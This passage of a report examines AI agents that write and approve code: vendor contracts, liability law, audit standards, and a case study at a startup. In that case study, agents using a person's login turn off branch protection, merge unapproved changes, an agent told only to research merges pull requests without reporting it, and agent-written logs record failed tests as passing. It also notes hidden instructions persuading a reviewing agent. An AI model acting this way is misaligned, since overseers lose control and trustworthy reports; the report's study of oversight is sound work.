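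The team also tests the reviewing agent. According to paddo, every past incident becomes a test case, and the team keeps a change to the agent's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the agent's score. If a customer were charged twice, for example, every later trial would include that fault. This partly answers Photoroom's complaint that the organisation learns nothing from blaming the last engineer in line. However, the agents are all Claude, so they may miss the same faults, which a later section examines. In one case paddo describes, Claude's review passed a change that counted a refund twice after a payment processor timed out, and other companies' models caught the error.

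From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. This is encouraging and better evidence than most teams publish, but the figures cover Claude Code's own repository, not Anthropic's main one, which receives 30,000 changes a day.

The number of reverts can rise even as the share of changes reverted falls, if the team merges enough additional changes. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, the team would have reverted about a fifth more changes in September than in June. Both figures are minimums, so the true number could be higher or lower. The number of faults that reach customers matters more to them than the share of changes that contain a fault.

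The share of changes reverted also misses several kinds of failure. A team can't revert a fault until someone notices it, and the double charge stayed hidden until the network slowed down. The team may also turn the feature off or write a new fix instead of reverting the change. An author who splits work into smaller changes lowers the share without making the product any safer. Better models could also account for some of the improvement, since no similar team kept its old process for comparison. Wang's team also tracks its incident rate, which measures harm more directly.

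According to Wang, the Claude Code team is working towards needing no more than one person for most changes. It tracks its progress by recording how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they leave and how long the change waits for them. That one person may be the author, so the team's idea of safety differs from the one behind GitHub's rule against self-approval, which requires a second person because the requester is too close to the work. The team expects that, for most changes, a second person would not catch enough to be worth their time.

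GitHub has weakened its own position, however. In August it announced that Copilot now gives a full review to changes that Copilot's coding agent wrote, and since September Copilot's approval can count. The September announcement mentions no exception for Copilot's own changes. If there isn't one, the rule stops the engineer who asked for a change, the one person who knows what it was for, from approving it, but lets Copilot approve its own work.

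### Whether a person's approval is worth requiring

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. Drawing on earlier findings rather than a new experiment, it claims that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that requiring people to review code that agents write is a dead end.

The first reason is that such review gives no real assurance. Human review made sense when one person checked another's work. Monperrus argues that an agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors that a person cannot see by reading a diff and only a full test run or an exhaustive analysis would reveal. The reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass and proper scrutiny would take too long.

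The second reason is scale. Osmani also argues that reviewers can't keep pace with agents. The review queue grows, people hurry, and the team loses both the agents' speed and the benefit of careful review. Monperrus adds that developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review.

The paper's proposal is less drastic than its title. A separate agent would review each change, and a person would step in when the agent was uncertain or the change crossed a set risk threshold. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. This is the third arrangement, with a broad definition of low risk.

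Monperrus considers five objections:

- Agents may miss defects without admitting any doubt. The paper recommends several independent agents, preferably based on different models, which must agree before a change merges, and training agents to abstain when they are unsure.
- An agent may overlook the same security flaws that it tends to write. Monperrus would give security sign-off to models that specialise in it.
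- An attacker could hide instructions in a change that persuade the reviewing agent to approve it. The paper concedes that nobody has fully solved this and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness.
- Agents may not understand a system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that reviewers seldom protect it anyway, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews do this better.
- An automated approval may leave nobody accountable. The reply is that ethical scrutiny belongs in the setting of requirements and in monitoring after release, with people handling the changes that agents flag.

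The last reply addresses only part of the objection. Requirements and monitoring may be the right places to consider privacy or bias, but they don't settle who must explain an ordinary fault in a change that an agent approved. The shop's requirement to retry failed payments more persistently was harmless. A team that adopts the proposal still needs an owner for each change and someone accountable for the threshold.

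Kamalı and colleagues start from the same bottleneck and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that AI reduces the effort of writing code but increases the effort and stakes of reviewing it, so review becomes the main place where an organisation controls what AI produces. They would have agents prepare the pull request, gather context, suggest reviewers and look for problems, while people make the decisions at key points. This division of work is meant to preserve judgement, accountability and the team's shared understanding of its code. It is also a proposal, and they have not tested it against a team that lets agents approve changes.

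Neither side has direct evidence on what a human approver adds to an agent's review. Monperrus cites a 2015 paper about Microsoft to support the claim that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny, but that paper was written long before agents. A trial at Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers comes closer to direct evidence. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an essay by the software vendor Unless, reports that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. Human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 per cent.

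Those testers were answering prompts that interrupted their own work, which isn't the same as reading a colleague's change. Still, the result supports Monperrus's claim that routine approval is a weak check. Human review could still be useful, because even a much weaker second check helps if it catches some of what the first one misses. Monperrus recognises this in arguing that the defects only a person would catch are becoming fewer. Monperrus also asserts, without measuring it, that the drawbacks of human review already outweigh its benefits. That could easily be true for a spelling correction but not for a change to payment code.

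The argument from scale is sounder, at least against reading everything. If Anthropic's staff spent five minutes on each of 30,000 changes a day, the work would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people doing nothing else. Most firms make far fewer changes. Monperrus writes that useful feedback routinely takes more than a day, but Farrag and Saber cite research at Google which found that 70 per cent of changes were committed within 24 hours of going out for review. Even at Anthropic's volume, people could still read the few changes that touch billing.

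Accountability is a weaker reason to require human approval for merges than it seems. A person who approves forty changes an hour can be named in the record but can't explain any of the changes. Human approval is more useful when the person can refuse for reasons an agent doesn't have, such as a promise to a customer. It is also useful when strangers can submit changes and might try to manipulate an agent, or when a mistake would be hard to undo.

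The shop's payment code meets the last of these conditions, and Monperrus would presumably class it as high risk too. Letting an agent approve it alone goes further than the paper recommends. The two positions differ mainly on the shop's other changes, the hundreds each week that alter a page layout or update a library. Monperrus has the better case on these, provided someone at the shop has decided which changes belong in this group and is prepared to defend the list.

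## What tool vendors answer for

The engineer, the approver and the administrator all work for the shop, but the vendor whose agents wrote and approved the faulty payment change does not. What the vendor owes the shop depends mainly on a contract, which somebody at the shop may have accepted with a click, and partly on law that no contract can override.

### The usual bargain

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared the terms for nine AI coding tools, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and the products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two researchers independently read 14 policy documents as they stood in February 2026, and discussed unclear clauses until they agreed. They found that the tools had much the same terms on rights and responsibility. The vendor gives the user whatever rights it holds in the code or text the tool generates. The user takes responsibility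 for whether that output works and is legal, and for the consequences of using it.

Treude thinks it made sense for contracts to treat what a tool does as the user's own act when the tool suggested a few lines and a programmer decided whether to keep them. The same wording now covers an agent that plans a change, edits a dozen files and opens a pull request. Developers may not know what they have agreed to, because they often see their duties only when they create an account and rarely in the tool itself.

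Several of the documents, including those for Cursor and Anthropic, are terms for individual users. Companies usually get a different contract, and some of the differences matter. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the *Master Services Agreement* from Anysphere, which makes Cursor, apply to businesses. The *Terms of Service* from Anysphere and GitHub apply to individuals.

| | Anthropic, business | Anysphere, business | Anysphere, individual | GitHub, individual |
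|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights in the output | Customer owns it | Customer gets Anysphere's rights | User gets Anysphere's rights | GitHub claims none |
| Duty to check | Customer evaluates whether it suits the use, and where a person should review it | Customer evaluates all risks | User evaluates and bears all risks | User reviews, tests and validates it before use |
| Promise of quality | None for output | Service will substantially match its documentation; none for output | None | None |
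| Claims the vendor will defend | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None | None |
| Limit on what the vendor pays | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past six months or $100, whichever is greater | No lost profits or indirect losses |

Under all four contracts, the vendor supplies the output "as is", so the buyer accepts it with any faults. All four also exclude lost profits, so the limits in the last row apply only to other losses. A shop that paid £500 a month could recover at most £6,000 under either business contract, and only after showing that the vendor had broken a promise.

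Anysphere's liability cap does not apply to its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the separate clause excluding lost revenue has no such exception. The cap also does not protect a customer that breaks the rules on use, which forbid sending Anysphere data covered by the card industry's security standard. An engineer who pasted real card records into Cursor to investigate the failed payments could therefore expose the shop to unlimited liability.

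### Cover for copyright claims

An indemnity is a promise to defend someone against a third party's claim and pay the resulting costs. Both business contracts include one, but only for intellectual property. The vendor might have to defend the shop if a programmer elsewhere sued because an agent had reproduced their code, but it would not have to if customers sued because they had paid twice.

Even the copyright cover has limits. Anthropic won't pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer changing the output or combining it with technology that Anthropic didn't supply, and most teams do both with generated code. Anysphere withdraws its cover for generated code if the customer has disabled the content filters. Similarly, for services with adjustable safety systems, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers to put specified safeguards in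 place before they are covered.

Treating copyright differently from defects makes some sense. The vendor chose the training data or the model, so it can judge better than its customers whether the output might copy somebody's work. The harm from a defect depends much more on what the customer does with the code. For example, the same faulty retry loop might send a newsletter twice in one product and charge a card twice in another.

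Individual users may have to cover the vendor's costs instead. GitHub's users promise to indemnify the company, including against claims over output they have built into their own products. If a freelance developer's Copilot-written code harmed someone and that person sued GitHub, the developer could in principle have to pay GitHub's legal costs.

### Comparing the contracts with the products

Treude suggested linking responsibility to particular events, such as approving a plan or merging a change. Farrag and Saber took up the idea by comparing vendors' contract terms with how the vendors describe their products.

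They archived 121 items in August 2026. Documentation for four tools made up 89 of them: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. Another 14 covered platform controls such as branch protection, and 18 were policy documents from seven providers (the makers of the four tools, JetBrains, Replit and Sourcegraph). Some pages appeared twice, so there were 107 distinct documents.

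The study follows a change through nine events: task assignment, plan approval, authorship, the opening of the pull request, automated checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. For each tool and event, Farrag and Saber recorded who may act, who acted and under what identity, who must check, and what record remains. They recorded who bears the consequences once per provider, because no contract divided that responsibility by event.

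Farrag made the first set of coding decisions alone. A second person then reclassified some of the checking mechanisms without seeing the original labels, and agreed with Farrag on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for whether a mechanism forces a check and 0.75 for who performs it. These are good scores, but they are based on only 13 and 12 decisions, so the confidence intervals are wide, at 0.44 to 1 and 0.28 to 1. Both disagreements were about the same GitHub rule, because the second coder couldn't find its quoted wording in the archive. The wording was missing because the archiving script had requested a page that didn't exist.

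That exercise did not test the comparison between terms and products, which one analyst made. The study's claims that something is missing need particular care. Farrag and Saber recorded eight such claims about the tools' documentation, and later readers refuted five by finding the relevant passage. Farrag and Saber report this, and they had other readers read the full sets of pages before publishing the revised version.

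The study's main finding about contracts is that the duty to check applies to output in general and not to any step in the work. A search of all 18 policy documents for words naming the nine events found no matches for five of them, including review and merge. The other four produced 70 matches, none of which referred to a step in software development. For example, "assignment" meant transferring a contract, and in one place "commit" described a subcontractor's promise. A developer who must validate output "before use" therefore can't tell from the contract whether that means before the merge or before the release.

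Farrag and Saber also found no documented record, for any tool at any event, that anyone had carried out the check the terms require. This too is a claim that something is missing, so a later reader may find an exception. The finding covers only what vendors document, and a team may keep better records of its own.

Customers usually have to turn on the necessary controls. Of the 18 checking mechanisms in the study, 15 stop work until a check happens, but customers can switch off, leave off or sometimes bypass 13 of those 15. Vendors don't state the default setting for nine of the 15. A company could therefore accept a duty to check every output without knowing whether its tools are set up to enforce those checks.

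### Cursor's terms and its approving agent

Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's individual terms, users are responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions and bear all the risks of using them. Anysphere added the language about risk in June 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). Yet Cursor also has an agent that approves pull requests it rates below the customer's risk limit, so the agent does the evaluation that the terms assign to the user.

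Farrag and Saber checked 32 archived items from Cursor's documentation and found no general rule that a person must approve an agent's change before it merges. The approving agent withholds approval if another Cursor reviewer reports a problem that needs human attention, and it may require human review when a change alters the approval policy. If neither applies, the customer's only part in evaluating the change may be a limit that someone set months earlier.

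Clause 1.7 comes closer to describing how people use agents. It covers a feature that runs generated code without review, and makes the user solely responsible for safeguards, testing, monitoring and any harm. It probably doesn't cover an agent that approves pull requests, because approving code isn't the same as running it, and no other clause mentions such an agent.

Farrag and Saber do not call this a contradiction. On an ordinary reading of the contract, users remain responsible for evaluation even when they delegate it, including to the vendor's own agent. But GitHub records the agent's approval much as it would a person's, so the approval doesn't show whether the customer evaluated anything.

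A business customer is in a slightly better position. Anysphere's business contract still requires the customer to evaluate the risks, but omits the phrase about bearing them all. It also promises that the service will work substantially as documented. If the agent approved a change that it had rated as riskier than the customer's limit allowed, the customer could argue that Anysphere had broken this promise. The argument would be much weaker if the agent had wrongly rated a dangerous change as low risk, because Anysphere disclaims accuracy and its documentation warns that the product does not replace a full code review.

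### GitHub's agent and its "output"

GitHub's documentation describes an agent that writes commits and opens pull requests, but its individual terms describe only an AI feature that receives input and returns output. GitHub introduced these definitions in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), well after coding agents had begun opening pull requests.

The only rule in the terms about acting through a machine concerns machine accounts. The person who sets up such an account accepts the terms on its behalf and remains responsible for what it does. The rule appears outside the section on AI features, which does not contain the words "agent" or "autonomous". Farrag and Saber conclude that this older rule currently governs agents' work.

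GitHub gives individuals a more explicit duty to check output than it gives companies. An individual must review, test and validate output before using it, but three documents that GitHub publishes for volume customers contain no such requirement. One of them, the generative AI supplement that took effect in March 2026, uses the word "agent" only for agents that the customer builds or adapts from a template. A clause headed "Shared Responsibility" makes the customer solely responsible for those agents.

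Farrag and Saber looked at other vendors' terms and found little support for one possible explanation, that vendors spell out duties for individuals and expect companies to know the general law. Anthropic includes a duty to check in both its individual and its business terms. Sourcegraph's business supplement on AI makes customers solely responsible for reviewing and validating output, even though it is shorter than GitHub's (647 words against 951).

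A company using Copilot may still have a duty to check despite the missing clause, because general law or a document outside the study may impose one. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, a company that buys through Microsoft is covered by its Microsoft agreement instead of GitHub's general terms, and the archived Copilot terms apply only to certain licences bought before 5 March 2026. A company may therefore have to find out how and when it bought the tool before it can say what it promised.

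### Liability that a contract cannot remove

A vendor's contract binds the parties who agreed to it, but someone injured by faulty software may never have seen the terms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives that person a claim that the manufacturer can't exclude by contract. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same day as the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under rules that date from 1985.

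The European Union's revised directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), expressly treats software as a product. An injured person generally has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. "Defective" here means less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so a program can work badly without being defective in this sense.

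A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, sells it under their own name, or develops it for their own use. This includes software developers and providers of AI systems. The company behind a coding agent is therefore the agent's manufacturer, and a firm that ships a program is that program's manufacturer, even if an agent wrote all of it.

It is less clear whether the vendor is also liable for code that its agent writes. The directive's introductory text treats "mere source code" as information, not as a product. An injured person might argue instead that the agent was defective, or that the vendor had supplied a faulty component of the finished program. Courts have not yet resolved these arguments under the new rules.

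The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. It excludes property used only for work, but a laptop used for both work and private purposes qualifies, as Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains.

A business customer cannot claim lost revenue under the directive. Only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim compensation, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

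Suppose the same mistake made an insulin pump's software repeat a dose because it had received no confirmation of the first. An injured patient could claim against the pump's manufacturer, which couldn't avoid liability by showing that one agent had written the code and another had approved it. The manufacturer might then try to recover its costs from the agents' vendor, but the vendor would rely on its cap of a year's fees, because the directive's ban on contractual exclusions protects the patient, not the manufacturer.

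The EU AI Act's human oversight duties would apply to a coding tool only if it counted as a high-risk system, and Farrag and Saber found nothing in the Act's classification that puts such tools in that category. If a tool did qualify, perhaps because an employer also used it to rate engineers' performance, the vendor would have to design it so that people could oversee it effectively, and the employer would have to assign that oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

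### Whether customers should carry the whole duty

The best reason for leaving the duty with customers is that they control how they use the code and when they release it. A vendor's agent can read a payment service's code, but the vendor doesn't choose the service's tests, decide whether a person should look at a change, or know how many people will pay through the service next week. The customer can also limit the damage from a faulty change by releasing it gradually and watching for duplicate charges.

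Price is another reason vendors limit their liability. Anysphere states in its terms for individual users that it would not offer the service on the same terms without those limits. A vendor that had to cover every customer's lost sales would need to charge much more for code that handled payments than for code that changed a page layout, and it would have to inspect customers' systems to tell the two apart.

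These reasons are convincing for an agent that writes code, but less so for one that approves it. A team buys an approving agent so that its engineers can stop reading some changes. The vendor charges for this review, but under the contract the customer remains responsible for it. The vendor may also be able to learn what its agent misses across many codebases, whereas each customer sees only its own.

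ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* predicts that after a serious failure, AI companies will say that nobody was ever meant to use the system without human supervision. That would be a reasonable defence for a tool that only suggests code. It would be harder to maintain for a vendor whose documentation explains how to let an agent approve changes with no person involved.

Still, customers choose to turn agent approval on. GitHub ships it switched off, and Farrag and Saber infer that Cursor does too. Customers also choose which files or risk levels it covers. If vendors had to pay for every fault their agents missed, they might make those agents approve almost nothing. A customer would then pay for a second agent and still have to review nearly every change.

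It would be fairer for a vendor to make narrower promises about what it controls than to insure its customers' sales. Farrag and Saber recommend that contracts name each mode in which the service approves changes or acts without confirmation, and state what the user must do in that mode. A vendor could also promise to keep its agent within the limits a customer has set, publish how often the agent misses serious faults, and explain a particular miss when a customer asks.

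Business customers currently have little right to an explanation. Anthropic and Anysphere each agree to try for 45 days to settle a dispute informally before it goes further, and Anysphere's contract provides for a meeting between executives. A customer could use that time to ask why the agent approved a faulty change. But neither contract requires the vendor to investigate the approval or disclose what it finds, so in Bovens's terms the customer is a weak forum.

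### The double charge in contract and statute

Suppose 300 customers paid £40 twice and the shop bought both agents on Anthropic's business terms. The shop has to return £12,000 that it was never entitled to keep. Its own losses are the engineers' time, any fees for reversing the payments, and sales to people who no longer trust it.

The indemnity doesn't help, because nobody is claiming that the code infringes their intellectual property. To recover its own losses, the shop would have to show that Anthropic broke a promise. But Anthropic supplied the output "as is", and the shop had agreed to decide whether it was suitable and whether a person should review it. The engineer never opened the diff, and no one else had to, because the setting let an agent approve every change.

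If the shop somehow won, it couldn't recover the lost sales, and the cap would limit any other damages to a year's fees, or £6,000 if it paid £500 a month. As a British company, it would have contracted with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, so it would have to take the dispute to an arbitrator in Dublin. That could easily cost more than the shop would recover.

Cursor's business contract would probably lead to the same result. The shop could cite its promise that the service works as documented, but the shop had set no threshold to keep the payment change from the agent. An agent that approved it within those settings would have done roughly what the documentation described.

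Buying the agents from different vendors would complicate matters without helping the shop much. The writing agent's vendor could point out that the shop had arranged a review, and the reviewing agent's vendor could reply that its product hadn't written the fault. Each vendor would have its own contract with its own limits.

The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, but some of the 300 customers might live in Ireland. Those customers could claim under it for an injury or a damaged possession, but not for a second £40 charge. For that, they would have to rely on their contract with the shop or on the rules that protect card payments. The shop can't claim under the directive at all, because only individuals can.

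The shop therefore bears almost all of the cost. It can still ask the vendor for a credit or a fix, and Anthropic's terms let a customer end the agreement at any time by giving notice. A small customer may get more from threatening to leave than from a legal claim.

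## What the records show about who decided

A manager, an auditor or a customer's bank may ask about the double charge weeks later, when nobody remembers much about one small change among thousands. The answer then depends largely on what the code platform recorded. For each pull request, GitHub records which account opened it, which accounts approved it, which version each approval applied to, the test results and which account merged it.

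An approval record can conflate which account approved a change, whether a person or an agent was operating it, and who decided the change was good enough. When developers approved changes by hand, the account's owner was usually the person who operated it and made the decision. Now an agent logged in as an engineer may be passing on the engineer's decision or making its own.

If the shop's reviewing agent had its own account, an investigator could see that no person had approved the payment change. If the agent had used a colleague's login, GitHub would show an ordinary approval by that colleague, who might never have heard of the change. The colleague would still be the first person asked to explain it, and would have trouble proving that they hadn't approved it.

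### What auditors expect

Companies that handle other people's money or data often have to show outsiders how they control changes. The standards auditors use differ on whether the reviewer must be a person.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, which business customers often request before they share confidential data. Criterion CC8.1 of the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), published by the American accountants' institute, AICPA, requires a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes to meet its objectives. The accompanying "points of focus", which describe what good controls usually include, call for a process to approve changes before implementation but don't mention a second person.

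Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the institute revised the points of focus in 2022 but did not change the criteria. In *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the accounting firm Wolf & Company interprets the revision to mean that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. That reading still doesn't require the approver to be human. A company largely chooses its own control, and the auditor tests whether the control is suitable and whether the company followed it.

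The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires firms to review their custom software for security flaws before release. The review can be manual, automated or both. If it is manual, someone other than the author must do it, and management must approve the change. Management here can mean anyone formally accountable for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review involves at least three people.

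The automated route has no matching rule about who reviews. A firm that replaces its reviewers with a tool is therefore exempt from the requirements for an independent reviewer and a manager's approval, although another clause still requires it to separate roles so that it deploys only reviewed and approved changes. The drafters probably had code scanners in mind. An assessor might reasonably ask whether an agent that reads a change and gives an opinion counts as the same kind of tool.

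Only SLSA, a set of graded security requirements for software producers, expressly requires human reviewers. At level 4, the highest level in its *Source* requirements, two or more "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, and the definition of a trusted person begins with "a human". The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final version, so an edit made after approval needs another review. SLSA added this level to its draft in spring 2025, according to a progress note (SLSA, 2025).

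SLSA allows an exception to its two-person requirement for a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to software libraries. The exception applies only if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent might technically meet this condition, since an engineer can't rewrite the vendor's program. But one engineer's instructions can completely change what the agent does, so granting it the exception would defeat much of the purpose of requiring two people.

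### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined how well one company could answer an auditor's questions from its records. The company was Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Its software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos. While preparing for a SOC 2 audit, the company chose to meet CC8.1, the change-management criterion, by requiring a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's before a change could enter the main branch or production.

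The engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers, and all three used agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one coordinated the work and ran merges, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used Manji's login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection.

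GitHub therefore treated an approval by one of Manji's agents as Manji's own. If an engineer's account had opened the pull request, the agent's approval met the requirement that a different account approve it.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji identified 657 of them as involving agents, either from explicit markers or by inference from the account that opened them. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. The transcripts went back only to 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

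For each merge, Manji asked whether two things had happened beforehand:

- An account other than the author's had approved the exact version that merged, and that approval still stood.
- The latest run of the required test on the same version had started and finished successfully.

A passing test or an approval can justify a merge only if it came before the merge and applied to the version that was merged. Manji checked GitHub's records against this rule instead of assuming that branch protection had worked, which also caught merges made while protection was off. The results below exclude 63 automatic library updates.

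| Period and destination | Merges | Passed both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

Of the 263 merges to the main branch from 3 October, 71 (27 per cent) rested only on an approval from Manji's account, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted all 71 approvals. An auditor looking at the branch would still see a perfect result for all 263. In 57 of the 71, the engineer's change carried a marker showing that an agent had helped to write it. GitHub recorded these 57 as one person approving another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

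### Why the 71 approvals have an unknown decider

In some of the 71 merges, Manji had decided to accept the change and an agent passed the decision on. In others, Manji left the decision to an agent with instructions to review the change critically. Manji kept no record of which merges were which, and both kinds leave the same entry on GitHub, so the merges don't show that a human decision was missing. The transcripts contain the agent's review and the command it issued, but they can't show what Manji had read.

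The other 192 merges are not a reliable human comparison either. They had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer reported having agents draft the reviews, then checking the findings and the final text before posting. The number of merges into main without a human decision could therefore be as low as zero or higher than 71.

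The approval record can also omit part of a person's decision. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix because a condition written in an approval doesn't block a merge. A request for changes would have blocked both.

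Manji was well placed to observe the work but far from neutral, having directed the agents, managed both engineers and chosen which incidents to record. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing. The perfect result covers only two weeks at one company, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The company can't release its transcripts, so outsiders can't repeat the main comparison.

Some of the findings are still well supported. Manji checked 30 of the matches between transcripts and GitHub events by hand and found one error, in a merge that a different agent command had performed. Self-interest is also unlikely to have produced the central result, because it reflects badly on Manji's own controls. We can't infer from this case how common the problem is elsewhere, but it does prove that a repository can pass a strict test of its approvals without showing whether a person made them.

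### Agents with the power to change the rules

Manji's login also let any agent using it switch off the protection that was supposed to constrain it. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed it, and that session and its helpers merged nine unapproved pull requests before restoring the rule.

Four days later, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds afterwards. From 30 September, during urgent security work, scripts removed the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards. An agent issued every change to protection that Manji found in the transcripts, although a person could have made other changes through GitHub's website that would not appear in the transcripts.

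Most of the 18 merges that failed Manji's test during the transition were deliberate exceptions, and the agents weren't necessarily acting against anyone's wishes. Seventeen of the 18 went into main or production. Thirteen of those 17 received approval afterwards, and the other four never did. CC8.1's points of focus provide for emergency changes, so an auditor might accept a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure more readily than no approval.

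Even a brief lapse in a control matters to someone relying on the record. Under SLSA, a change that enters a branch while a control is off breaks that control's continuity, and the organisation has to re-establish it from a later version. At Bashi AI, an auditor who looked only at GitHub's current settings would have missed the earlier lapses. The company's GitHub plan didn't include API access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from the transcripts and the team's change log.

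That change log had faults too. On 1 October, while protection was off, the merge script checked a summary status instead of the required test and merged four changes. The log recorded all four as passing, but the required test had failed on three and had not started on the fourth when it merged. Agents had helped write the log, so its errors are a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of whether it followed the rules.

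Agents also acted on branches that the rules didn't cover. On 14 October, the team had a chain of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. The coordinating agent merged the upper seven in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request, so six had approvals only for earlier versions when the agent merged them, eight to eleven minutes before their tests started. The merges didn't break the company's rule because they were into working branches. When the combined change reached the main branch, GitHub required a new approval and a passing test. But the history still lists the seven merges under Manji's account, although an agent planned and carried them out.

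Written instructions were a weak substitute for limits on access. In August, an agent that had been told only to research and report merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report didn't mention this, and the team found out through a routine query. Corrections after incidents like this became standing rules that later sessions could read. Of 45 such rules from late September and early October, only 3 had a mechanism to enforce them, 7 had a partial one, and 35 were just text. An AI model helped sort the rules and no second person checked the sorting, so this split is less certain than the merge counts.

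### The merge actor in public repositories

Manji could compare GitHub's records with transcripts, but researchers who study public repositories usually have only the records. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) used such records to classify 29,585 pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, that involved five AI coding tools. They used the first commit to identify who started each pull request and treated the account that merged it as the approver.

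An account counted as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a word such as "bot", "copilot" or "claude". Every other account counted as human. By this measure, agents merged 54 pull requests, or 0.24 per cent of all merged pull requests.

Even those 54 merges are poor evidence that an agent decided anything. In 33 cases, a person had reviewed the change before a bot merged it, so the bot probably just carried out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent might have decided to merge them, but someone might equally have set the repository to merge any change that passed its tests. Chung and Hassan treat the 21 as an upper limit on the merges that agents decided on themselves.

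The Bashi AI case shows why a merge recorded under a person's account may not have been made by a person. From 28 September, Manji's account made 317 of the company's 332 merges, excluding library updates. Manji traced 310 of these to agents or their scripts. Chung and Hassan's method would have attributed all 317 to a human. They checked their name-matching against GitHub's labels and found few errors, but GitHub labels a personal account as human even when an agent is using it.

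The merge actor is good evidence of which credentials were used for the last step, but of little else, because a bot can merge a change after a human decision and a person's account can merge one after an agent's decision. Review events have the same limit, as Chung and Hassan note that a thirty-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review look identical in their data.

The problem may also affect their main finding. They report that agents started at least 96 per cent of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6 per cent of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. They interpret this as a difference in how people and agents divide the work. But the tools also sign their work differently, so some of the gap could be a difference in labelling. If a tool commits under its user's name, its pull requests would look human-led however much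 of the work it did.

### How tools label an agent's work

Farrag and Saber found that some vendors name the agent as the author of its work and credit the person, while others use the person's account and add a label for the agent.

| Tool | Name on the work | How the other party appears |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's cloud agent | Copilot is the author of the commit | The person who gave the task is the co-author |
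| Devin | Devin's bot is the author of commits made through chat | Comments that a user writes in Devin's review tool appear under the user's account |
| Claude Code | Replies to reviewers appear under the person's account | A label in the reply identifies Claude; commits name the model as co-author unless the user turns this off |
| Cursor's cloud agent | A verified badge shows that the commit came from Cursor | The documentation does not specify whether the person or the agent is the author |

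Copilot's format gives an investigator the most information. Since March, each commit has also linked to the agent's session logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Since April, the agent has signed its commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). The signature lets a reader verify that Copilot made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. A shop using Copilot could quickly find out who asked for more persistent retries and what the agent did in response.

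"Co-author" is a slightly misleading label for someone who may not have written or read any of the code, but it does identify the person who gave the task, which helps a team that uses author ownership. None of these labels shows who accepted the finished change. A signature doesn't either, because it verifies only where a commit came from. A separate approval, perhaps by an agent using somebody's login, can put the change into production.

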